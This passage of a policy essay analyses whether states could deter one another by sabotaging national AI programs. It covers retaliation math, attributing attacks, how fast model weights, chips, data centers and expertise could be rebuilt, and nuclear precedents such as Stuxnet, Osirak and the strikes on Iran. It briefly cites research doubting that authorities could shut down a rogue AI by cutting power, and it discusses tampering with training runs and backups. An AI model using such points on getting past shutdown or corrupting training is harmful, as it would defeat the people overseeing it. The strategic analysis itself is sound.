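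The laggard's row illustrates Mueller's warning that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own program to stop the leader's. Certain retaliation brings the laggard's total expected loss to 90, far below the 200 it gains. If it had few spare chips and the same kind of attack set it back twice as far, the total would rise to 170, still less than its gain.

The beliefs that make an attack attractive can also weaken the threat of retaliation. According to a RAND paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, preventive attacks are most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect changes to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. A laggard that believed this would put a very high value on delaying the leader, which raises V(D). It would also see little value in its own second-place program, since it would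 expect the winner to take nearly everything, and this lowers R.

A country such as Russia, with no frontier program, has almost nothing for the victim to sabotage in return. It may use foreign or open models, but losing some of the computers that run them would be a minor inconvenience. Burdette and Demelash consider two reasons a state might go to war over AGI: to secure its advantages for itself, or to deny them to a rival. A state with a comparable program might have both motives, but one with no serious prospect of building AGI has only the second, and an attack on its computers would not weaken that motive.

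States without frontier programs can already attack data centers. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. These were wartime attacks on commercial sites, not an attempt to win an AI race, but Iran had no comparable industry to lose if its enemies responded in kind. To deter such a country, a victim would have to threaten something outside AI.

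Reciprocal sabotage is therefore most effective against a leader that wants to hold back a laggard. That has some value, because a leader might be tempted to make its advantage permanent. But the fear that motivates MAIM is mostly about countries that are falling behind, and the threat of reciprocal sabotage is least effective against them.

The calculation for equals also assumes that a country can avoid sabotage by refraining from it. But reciprocal sabotage is credible because the victim would want to do it anyway. For the same reason, a rival that benefits from delaying the country's program may attack even if no one has attacked it first.

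Suppose country A thinks there is a 60% chance that country B will sabotage its program if A attacks, and a 50% chance if A does nothing. Attacking raises the risk by only ten percentage points, so with R at 150, the extra expected harm is 15 rather than 90. Adding the cost of the operation brings the total to 25, well below the 100 that A would gain. For the threat to deter A, B has to convince A that B will leave A's program alone if A doesn't attack. Promises not to attack first, like those Mazarr proposes, would make threats of retaliation more effective if the countries believed them.

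### Knowing that there was an attack

Training runs fail for ordinary reasons. Chips break, software has bugs, and a new method that worked on a small model may not work on a large one. So before it can retaliate, a government has to decide whether a disappointing result was sabotage.

Suppose that rivals sabotage 5% of a country's large training runs, that sabotage causes a serious setback 80% of the time, and that 20% of the other runs suffer a similar setback by accident. In 1,000 runs, sabotage would cause 40 setbacks and accidents would cause 190, so the chance that any particular setback was caused by sabotage would be about 17%.

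If an investigation found evidence ten times as likely to appear after sabotage as after an accident, the chance of sabotage would rise to about 68%. But the government would still need to know who was responsible. If it was 75% confident that it had identified the right rival, assuming there had been an attack, retaliation would have only about a 51% chance of punishing a guilty country. Few governments would risk confronting a nuclear power on those odds.

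Developers may do better than this at noticing interference. Abecassis points out that they track a model's performance closely during training, so they would plausibly detect a problem long before the run ended. Detecting it early reduces the damage and lets engineers examine the evidence while it is fresh, but it doesn't establish whether the cause was a careless colleague or a foreign intelligence service.

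RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise, run four times, in which participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. They had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attribution was a key need, because participants favored incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. A government that guessed wrong might attack a country whose help it needed. Everyone in the scenario could see that something terrible had happened, whereas a single failed training run might not prompt officials to meet at all.

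Retaliating in secret creates the same confusion for the original attacker. When its training run fails, it must work out whether the cause was an accident, retaliation, or an unprovoked attack by another country. If it concludes that the failure was an accident, it suffers the harm without learning that sabotage brings punishment. If it blames an innocent third country, it may attack that country. The original victim could avoid this by privately admitting responsibility, but it would give up the deniability that made secret retaliation relatively safe.

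A state without a frontier program could exploit uncertainty about who is responsible for sabotage. If it sabotaged an American project and left signs pointing to China, for example, the two leading countries might damage each other's programs, while it had nothing comparable to lose. The risk of exposure would restrain it somewhat, but the punishment would again have to be something other than sabotage of an AI program.

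### Mutual sabotage in tabletop games

In the tabletop games Abecassis describes, mutual sabotage slowed both sides without stopping either. He does not say how many games were played, so readers cannot tell how often the result was different.

One of the games, which he calls *Superintelligence Rising*, is probably Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a group of academics has been developing this tabletop game since 2019. Players take the roles of government leaders and company executives. People who have run Intelligence Rising observed a similar pattern when players disrupted the chip supply. AI progress slowed but did not stop, and the situation became less stable.

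These results suggest that the ability to retaliate in kind does not prevent sabotage. Both sides in Abecassis's games could sabotage each other, and both did. One would expect this if each side thought the other would attack anyway, or if losing some time mattered less than keeping up. The sabotage may have stayed limited because both sides kept it secret and neither suffered enough harm to risk something worse.

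The games are better evidence about what players choose to do than about what sabotage can achieve. A player can decide to attack a data center, but the rules, the dice or the person running the game determine how many months of delay the attack causes. If the designers assume that sabotage causes moderate delays, players will see moderate delays. A real government that had lost a year of work when it believed a year could be decisive might also be much less willing than a player to settle for sabotage in return.

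## How fast a disabled AI program could be rebuilt

How long sabotage delays an AI program depends on which part it damages. Engineers can reload a model from a backup within hours, while a new data center can take more than three years to build. The slowest part to recover usually sets the delay, unless the victim has a substitute, such as another company's chips or a nearly finished site.

### Weights and code

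A model with two trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), each stored in two bytes, would take up four terabytes, which fits on one external hard drive. To resume an interrupted training run, engineers also need the training software's record of how each parameter has been changing. This typically raises the total to about 14 bytes per parameter, or 28 terabytes. Twenty copies of that would need 560 terabytes of storage, which costs less than a few of Nvidia's B300 chips, priced at roughly $40,000 each in estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. The code takes up much less space.

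At least some copies of the model must be offline, because a hacker who can delete a model can usually delete any backup on the same network. Each copy also gives spies another target, so a company that worries more about theft than destruction may keep very few. Encrypting the copies and storing the key elsewhere makes them less risky to keep. If a data center is completely destroyed, a company with a good offline copy from the previous evening loses only a day of training, plus the time it takes to find other chips.

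If an attacker did destroy every copy, the owner would have to train the model again. The largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of its data, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it manages 40% of that in practice, the training time in seconds is:

5 × 10²⁶ / (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴)

The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing power of 1,475,000 H100s in late November 2026, according to Epoch AI's list of large sites. Colossus 2 could repeat the run in about ten days. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would need about six months, even if its less mature software were equally efficient. A run ten times as large would take about three months at Colossus 2 and about five years at the Huawei site.

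Backups protect much less well against tampering. Suppose a company saves a copy of a model every week, and on March 1 a hacker changes the software that selects its training data. If engineers notice on June 1, every copy from those three months has the same fault. They have to go back to the last copy from February and repeat three months of training. If they know only that the tampering began after New Year, they may have to go back to a copy from December.

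Companies can use checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents, to confirm that nobody has altered a copy since it was saved. But a checksum can't show whether the model was sound when it was saved. Engineers could restart from an old copy on separate machines, repeat a short stretch of training, and compare the results with the original run. However, small differences are normal even without tampering because different chips round numbers differently, so engineers could mistake the effects of a subtle attack for rounding differences.

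Suspicion of tampering can be enough to delay a rebuild. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, lists damage to a model's integrity among the risks of a cyberattack on an AI data center, and warns that hackers who have stolen a model can create vulnerabilities in it. A company might accept a small chance of a hidden fault in a chatbot, but a government would be much less willing to accept one in a model used for military planning. If investigators found signs of an intruder and could not rule out tampering, the government might abandon a sound model. Keeping a trusted older model limits the loss, because its owner can use it during the investigation.

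### Chips

Chips are harder to replace. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, defined as the total number of 8-bit operations a group of chips can perform per second divided by the number one H100 can perform. This is a theoretical measure, and actual performance also depends on memory, software, and the connections between chips.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If installation took three months, only about 16 million of these were running, and the other 4 million or so were with server assemblers, in transit, or waiting to be installed. These uninstalled chips amounted to more than OpenAI and Anthropic together were probably using, and an attack on working data centers would have missed many of them. Chipmakers' unsold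 stock is additional, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't count it.

The United States has 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, and China has about 10%, including the chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies had roughly 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to New York Times figures in the newsletter post *Weekly*. Smuggling had added another 660,000, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), though the true number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. China therefore had about 1.8 million in total, not much more than Colossus 2 has now.

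Individual companies can be much more exposed than their countries. At the end of 2025, two sites in Memphis had about 550,000 of the 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents that xAI was using, so attacks on one city could have stopped most of its work. One campus in Indiana had perhaps half of Anthropic's capacity. The risk to a whole country is more spread out. In September 2026, the database behind Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 large sites worldwide, with an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity, so an attacker that destroyed all of them would still have missed more than half.

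Chipmakers produce new chips quickly compared with the number already in use. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 880,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

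But both countries rely on factories elsewhere. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and the Taiwanese company TSMC earns 70% of the revenue of the world's contract chipmakers. American trade figures understate this dependence because Mexico, which also supplies servers to the United States, was itself buying heavily from Taiwan. In the first half of 2026, Taiwan supplied 36% of American server imports and Mexico supplied 34.5%, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*. Mexico's imports from Taiwan, led by computer servers, grew 146% in the year to June, according to S&P Global (2026).

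China's biggest problem is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and processors from TSMC. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in large amounts of both, and Epoch AI assumes it will use up the stockpile in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

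Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making advanced chips domestically to avoid the risk of a crisis over Taiwan. Domestic production would also make an AI program quicker to rebuild after sabotage, which is in some tension with their wish to keep AI projects vulnerable.

### Sites and power

Few AI data centers other than the Gulf sites Iran bombed in 2026 have come under military attack, so ordinary construction times are the best available guide to rebuilding. Large sites take between just over a year and about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's satellite images and permits. The very largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years. A site that lost only its cooling equipment would presumably need much less time, since the building and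 grid connection would still be there.

Rebuilding a site to its old size may also not restore its owner's competitive position, because the largest sites are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If this continued, the world's largest data center, rebuilt to its old size over two years, would reopen with less than a tenth of the new record holder's capacity.

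Power equipment could take longer to replace than the building. A site needs large transformers to convert high-voltage electricity from the grid into a form it can use, and manufacturers usually make these to order. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait at 128 weeks in 2025, almost two and a half years. A utility could use a spare or take a transformer from a less important site, but the spares would soon run out if an attacker destroyed many transformers at once.

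On-site generators protect against a brief loss of the grid. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting off its electricity. One reason to doubt that they could is that backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that cut them off from the grid. The same equipment would keep a data center running if a saboteur attacked only the power lines. But backup generators need fuel deliveries, and a permanent power plant next to the data center would be another target at the same site.

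Attackers can also reach a site through its suppliers. In 2024, hackers used ransomware against Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centers. Lee reports that the incident affected a data center's power and operations.

A growing industry always has sites nearing completion, which shortens some of these delays. If a strike destroyed one site and its owner had another due to open in three months, the owner could move its most important work there. It would lose the extra capacity it had expected from the new site, but would not have to wait two years before training anything.

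### Knowledge that no backup holds

A laboratory's files seldom record everything its researchers have learned. They may show which setting a training run used, but not that three others failed or that an engineer saved the run by noticing the warning signs early. A new team with the weights and the code could use the model immediately, but might take months to become good at building the next one.

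The same problem arises in chipmaking. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that a good part of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers and in knowledge held by a few people. It predicts that China would struggle to win these employees' cooperation or recreate the talent base after a war. The evidence is thin, but if the post is right, a country that lost access to Taiwanese engineers could not catch up just by buying the same machines.

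Companies can reduce their dependence on individuals by rotating staff and writing more down. But documents are much easier to steal than an engineer's experience, so writing more down conflicts with secrecy, just as keeping extra copies of the weights does. Most forms of sabotage leave the staff unharmed, and the staff may even understand the system better after taking it apart to find the damage. Recovery would be slowest if an attacker killed key people or frightened them into leaving.

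### Training across several sites

A country could recover sooner if it could train one model on the surviving chips at several sites. In ordinary training, every chip works on a different portion of the data, and they all combine their results before the next step. With a two-trillion-parameter model and one step every ten seconds, each site might have to send about four terabytes of updates per step, or 400 gigabytes a second. Very few long-distance connections can carry that much data.

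Developers can build better connections between sites. Training across multiple buildings and campuses is a growing focus for the industry, according to the newsletter article *Data Centers 2026*. It ranks Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, each made up of several campuses, as the two largest. In 2025, Nvidia's engineers tested training a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips split between two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart, and reported 96% of the speed of a single site.

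The alternative is low-communication training, in which each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps a hundred steps before the sites combine their changes. In the example above, this would cut the traffic from 400 gigabytes a second to four. The startup Prime Intellect used this method in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a ten-billion-parameter model, on machines across three continents. The machines spent between 83% and 96% of their time computing, depending on how widely they were spread. But the model was tiny compared with frontier models, and combining changes less often can make each training step somewhat less effective.

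China needs these methods more because its computing capacity is divided among many developers. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that this division and a high rate of defects make large training runs much harder, though not impossible. In December 2025, China activated a computing network that connects 40 cities and is supposed to achieve 98% of the efficiency of a single data center, according to Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*. Introl is a vendor, and a general figure for a network is weaker evidence than the measured speed of a large training run would be.

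The efficiency lost by spreading chips across sites matters little compared with the loss of a site. Suppose a developer has a million chips in one building and an attack destroys them all. If the chips had been split equally among five sites, with a 10% efficiency loss from working together, the developer would normally have had the equivalent of 900,000. After losing one site, it would still have the equivalent of 720,000, and a training run with 60 days left would take 75.

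Spreading the chips out provides much less protection against tampering. All five sites would run the same software and regularly exchange their changes to the model, so a fault that a hacker introduced at one site could reach the others within minutes.

### How long it would take to replace half the chips

Suppose an attack had destroyed half of a country's AI chips at the end of 2025. The United States had about 11.5 million H100-equivalents, or 72% of the 16 million then running. It would have lost about 5.8 million. China would have lost 0.9 million of its 1.8 million. The table shows how long each country would have needed to replace the lost chips, not counting installation time.

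| Source of replacement chips | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The government requisitions surviving commercial chips | Weeks | Weeks to months |
| New production only | About 4 months | About 12 months |
| Imports cut off | About 3.5 years | About 2 to 4 years |

**Requisition.** Most of the world's AI chips are used outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 20% to 30% of the running total at the end of 2025, and that the laboratories inside Google and Meta had roughly another 15%. If the five together had 40%, they used 6.4 million H100-equivalents. After the attack, 5.8 million would still be running in the United States, so the government could restore about 90% of the laboratories' capacity by giving them every surviving chip. Online advertising, cloud services and smaller AI companies would lose their computers as a result.

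The owners of AI chips would be easy to find, since five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Epoch AI's estimate. Companies can also rent chips to competitors. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. In an emergency, a government could presumably force similar arrangements, although the companies might go to court.

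China's surviving chips would be harder to combine, but a single important project would not need them all. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If these were about as powerful as the average Huawei chip of 2026, they amounted to roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents. The surviving 0.9 million H100-equivalents would be enough for about 30 such clusters.

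The reserve of chips outside the leading laboratories may shrink, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding chips faster than the rest of the industry. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, their combined share of the world's capacity grows from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to about 80% within five. If that happened, a government would find few spare chips outside the laboratories it was trying to help.

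New production could replace the United States' losses in a little over four months if the country received 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output, or about 1.4 million H100-equivalents a month. Google's and Amazon's chips would shorten that time. Installation would add a little to it. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late that year it needed only weeks. Finding enough buildings could be a bigger problem if the attack had destroyed the data centers along with the chips.

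The country would have received these chips anyway, so it would still be behind after four months. But the delay caused by the same loss would shrink as production grew. If supply were 2.5 times as large a year later, 5.8 million H100-equivalents would equal less than two months of deliveries, so the country would be less than two months behind.

China would wait about 12 months at Huawei's 2026 rate of production, though imports could shorten the wait. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Trump administration announced plans in December 2025 to approve sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the most powerful AI chip ever approved for export there. Smugglers might also bring in more chips.

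A war over Taiwan could stop new chips from arriving when the United States needed replacements. If the country could still get a tenth of its normal supply (an invented figure), recovery would take about three and a half years. Chips already delivered but not yet running could make up much of the shortfall, unless the attacker had destroyed them too.

Using only domestic high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could make an estimated 1% of Nvidia's output, or about 230,000 H100-equivalents a year. At that rate, China would need four years to replace 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or about two if Nvidia's output grew 2.5-fold each year and Huawei's stayed at 1% of it. Huawei can also make chips with slower domestic memory. These are better suited to running models than to training them, but they could free other chips for training.

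To destroy half of the United States' chips, which is about 36% of the world's AI computing capacity, an attacker would have to destroy most of the large sites that Epoch AI has found. That would mean war and retaliation. A covert attack would more likely disable one site or spoil one training run, and the victim could often recover by moving the work to other chips.

In an earlier example with no threat of retaliation, sabotage stopped being worthwhile only once resilience had cut the resulting delay to about five weeks. On these figures, a country that lost half its chips would recover that soon only if it could quickly requisition more. After a smaller attack, a country with clean backups and a second site might recover that soon without emergency powers.

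### The delay compared with the pace of progress

A four-month delay matters more in a fast-moving industry, where it can amount to a generation of progress. In November 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If a country stops for D months while its rival continues on this trend, the rival's time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(D/3.6).

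| Delay | Rival's time horizon compared with the victim's |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | About 1.1 times as long |
| 4 months | About 2.2 times as long |
| 12 months | About 10 times as long |
| 24 months | About 100 times as long |

These ratios probably overstate the effect of losing chips, because the victim's progress would not stop completely. Its researchers could continue to improve their methods on smaller models and apply what they learned once they had more chips. A country also does not become ten times as powerful because its models can complete tasks ten times as long. Still, METR's trend suggests that a year's delay would be a serious setback.

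Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit how far behind a country can fall. In December 2026, the researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. A country that had lost all its own models could start using an open-weight one the same day, on whatever servers had survived.

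Open models are an imperfect fallback for the United States because the best one was Chinese and the best American one was about six months behind the closed models. If Washington suspected that China had sabotaged its program, it would be reluctant to rely on a Chinese replacement that might contain hidden flaws. Leading companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell, and losing the stronger ones would set a country back further than Raschka's comparison suggests. An open model would restore what a program could do but not its ability to develop the next model.

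Whether a delay of a few months is decisive depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Suppose one of two equally advanced countries sabotages the other's program and stops it for four months. If each new generation of models takes four months to develop, the victim falls one generation behind. It could tolerate that for years, and might close the gap by hiring the rival's researchers or studying its products.

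Now suppose each generation does so much of the research for the next that the next takes half as long to develop. The attacker needs four months for its first new generation, two for the second, one for the third, and so on. It finishes seven generations in just under eight months. The victim starts four months late and completes its first generation at the end of the eighth month, six generations behind.

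Development time could not keep halving for long, because experiments need chips, which take time to make. If the acceleration stopped after the third generation and each later one took a month, the victim would eventually settle at four generations behind. It would have lost four months in both cases, but four months at the faster pace would contain four times as much progress. The attacker might use that lead to protect its own program or attack the victim's again.

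The type of damage also matters more if AI systems do the research that improves AI. After a corrupted training run, the victim could still use its existing AI systems for research, but destroying half its chips would force it to run fewer of them while it tried to catch up, so its delay would keep growing after the attack.

A government that expected this kind of acceleration could keep a reserve of chips at a separate site, already connected to power and loaded with a trusted model. The reserve would have to be large enough to run a serious research program. If it held 10% of the country's chips and they sat idle, the country would give up a tenth of its capacity every month to avoid losing several months at once. It would be less wasteful to use the reserve for ordinary commercial work and practice switching it over to research, as long as its operators could keep the trusted model offline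 until they needed it.

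## What nuclear programs did after being sabotaged or bombed

Nobody has yet crippled a national AI program, so estimates of how fast one could recover rely on data such as construction times and chip deliveries. Governments have attacked several nuclear programs, though such attacks are relatively rare, according to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Inspectors and historians have followed the results of some of these attacks for years.

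A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges raise that share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed. Most nuclear power stations use fuel enriched to 3–5%, while bombs usually need about 90%.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was a computer worm that tampered with the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's largest known enrichment plant. Most experts think the United States and Israel made it. *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), by the political scientist Jon Lindsay, describes it as the first computer network attack known to have caused physical damage across international borders.

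Much of the evidence of damage comes from counts by inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. Natanz had 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009, and by the following February Iran had disconnected about 1,000 of them, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, inferred that these machines had broken. Iran's IR-1 centrifuges often failed anyway, but the analysts thought Stuxnet could explain why more had failed than they expected.

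Iran soon replaced the lost machines. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that in February 2011 the same three analysts called the effect of the attack "significant". But they also found that it had not even delayed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium, according to Iran Times. They considered the effect significant partly because Iran might have had the materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. It had deployed 9,000 and lost perhaps 1,000 in routine operation and another 1,000 to the worm, which left enough for 1,000 to 4,000 more. A few more attacks of the same size could have used up that reserve.

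Other researchers doubted that Stuxnet had much effect. The Cato Institute's *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work* reports that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, and quotes Lindsay's conclusion that Stuxnet caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, argued that the evidence of any impact was circumstantial and that the attack might even have benefited Iran. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she says that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants and could progress quietly while the rest of the world believed it had suffered a major setback.

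These accounts are closer than they sound, because much of the disagreement is about what to compare Iran's output with. Barzashka sees no setback but accepts that growth might otherwise have been faster. Suppose an attack holds a plant's output at 100 for a year in which it would have grown to 150. The records show no decline, but if growth then resumes at the old pace, the plant is still a year behind. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, makes this kind of comparison when it credits the worm with delaying enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach the 2015 nuclear deal. Nobody can observe how fast Natanz would have grown without Stuxnet, so the records cannot show how much time the attackers gained.

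### Osirak

In June 1981, Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Israel wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing it later might have caused a meltdown, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The raid achieved its immediate aim, since Iraq never got a working reactor at Osirak.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses new Iraqi sources to trace the effects of the Osirak raid. Before the raid, Iraq's nuclear work had been drifting, with political support that was "inconsistent at best", according to a summary of her findings in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. She found that the raid led Iraq to start a secret nuclear weapons program but forced it to take a harder and slower technical route. The program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq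 was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb.

The size of Iraq's nuclear program and its closeness to a bomb surprised United Nations inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, according to The American Conservative's *Attacking Iran All But Guarantees Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. That is hard to reconcile with the view of one supporter of the raid, quoted by the political science blog Duck of Minerva, that it had halted Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions "forever, as it turned out". The war and the inspections ended the program, not the raid.

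The claim that the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb is easier to defend. Iraq had to learn to enrich uranium instead of using a reactor it had already paid for, and it still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The length of the delay depends on what Iraq would have done with the reactor. Osirak was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and Iraq would probably have lost its supply of foreign fuel if it had tried. If Iraq's program would otherwise have continued without a firm commitment to a bomb, the raid created much of the danger it was meant to prevent. If Saddam would have committed himself to a bomb anyway, the raid closed off one poor route to building it.

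### Iran since June 2025

Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites from June 13 to 24, 2025, and the United States struck three of them on June 22. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the attacks affected seven declared facilities that had contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges, more than 20 times as many as Stuxnet did. In its view, this left "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants (Iran International, *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says*, 2025).

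The bombing may not have destroyed Iran's most valuable material, the estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% that it had on the day the attacks began. Iran told the IAEA as the strikes started that it had taken "special measures" to protect its equipment and materials, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. It has not said what happened to the uranium. With further processing, it could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

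A store this small matters because most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning. The standard formula gives each kilogram of uranium a value that depends on x, its share of uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The enrichment work required is the value of everything that comes out of the centrifuges, including the leftovers, minus the value of what went in. If the leftovers are 20% enriched, making one kilogram of 90% uranium takes 1.75 kilograms of 60% uranium and about 2.2 units of work. Producing those 1.75 kilograms from natural uranium, with leftovers at 0.3%, would have taken about 220 units. Iran had therefore already done about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%.

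At that rate, the whole stock would yield about 250 kilograms of 90% uranium. Two hundred centrifuges, each doing an assumed five units of enrichment work a year, could produce 25 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, in about three weeks and all 250 in about seven months. Iran would still have to recover the uranium, turn the gas into metal and build a weapon, and the strikes also hit plants it would normally have used for some of that processing. But an attacker that destroyed 99% of Iran's centrifuges might still leave enough to enrich this uranium.

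Inspectors cannot tell how much of Iran's nuclear program survives. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, and canceled the agreement in November after a critical resolution by the agency's board. In early 2026, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked for access, but Iran refused, having already told it that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". By February 27, satellite images also showed unexplained work at the bombed enrichment sites, according to Bloomberg's *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026).

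The next day, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The new attacks damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz and severely damaged a plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. In June, President Trump signed an agreement that let Iran sell oil freely and called for it to dilute its highly enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). But by July, American strikes had resumed. US intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

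Iran has put more effort into new tunnels than into repairing the bombed plants. Ynet's *Iran’s 'insurance policy'?* (2026) reported little movement at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in July, while work continued at Pickaxe Mountain, a site near Natanz that lies up to 100 meters underground. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building there in 2026 than in any earlier year. Ynet's *Iran accelerates construction at deeply buried nuclear site* (2026) cites a CNN report that the site is believed to be able to withstand powerful bunker-busting bombs and that the United States is developing ways to strike it. The site did not appear to be processing nuclear material yet, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of Bermudez's findings, published under the same title. An earlier CSIS analysis suggested that Iran might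 simply be finishing a centrifuge assembly plant it had planned before the attacks.

In November 2026, the uranium was still unaccounted for, and the Bushehr power plant was the only site that inspectors had recently visited. Iran had declared an enrichment plant on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA was due to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats think the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

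The two governments were negotiating quietly that month (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). They had no final peace deal, and Trump said that if the United States attacked again it would "definitely hit Pickaxe Mountain" (Cook, 2026, *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*). Satellite images also showed another tunnel complex under construction, possibly a missile base. Seventeen months after the first strikes, there was no public evidence that Iran had restored enrichment to near its old scale, though a small hidden plant would be much harder to rule out.

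### What decided how fast they recovered

| Attack | What it destroyed | What survived | Recovery | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | The plant, its staff and most of its machines | Months | Replaced the machines and produced more uranium |
| Osirak, 1981 | A reactor | Scientists and some other technology | Close to a bomb by another route after about ten years | Began a secret weapons program |
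| Iran, 2025–26 | Nearly 22,000 centrifuges and much of three enrichment plants | Technical knowledge and possibly the 60% uranium | Incomplete after 17 months | Shut out inspectors and built underground |

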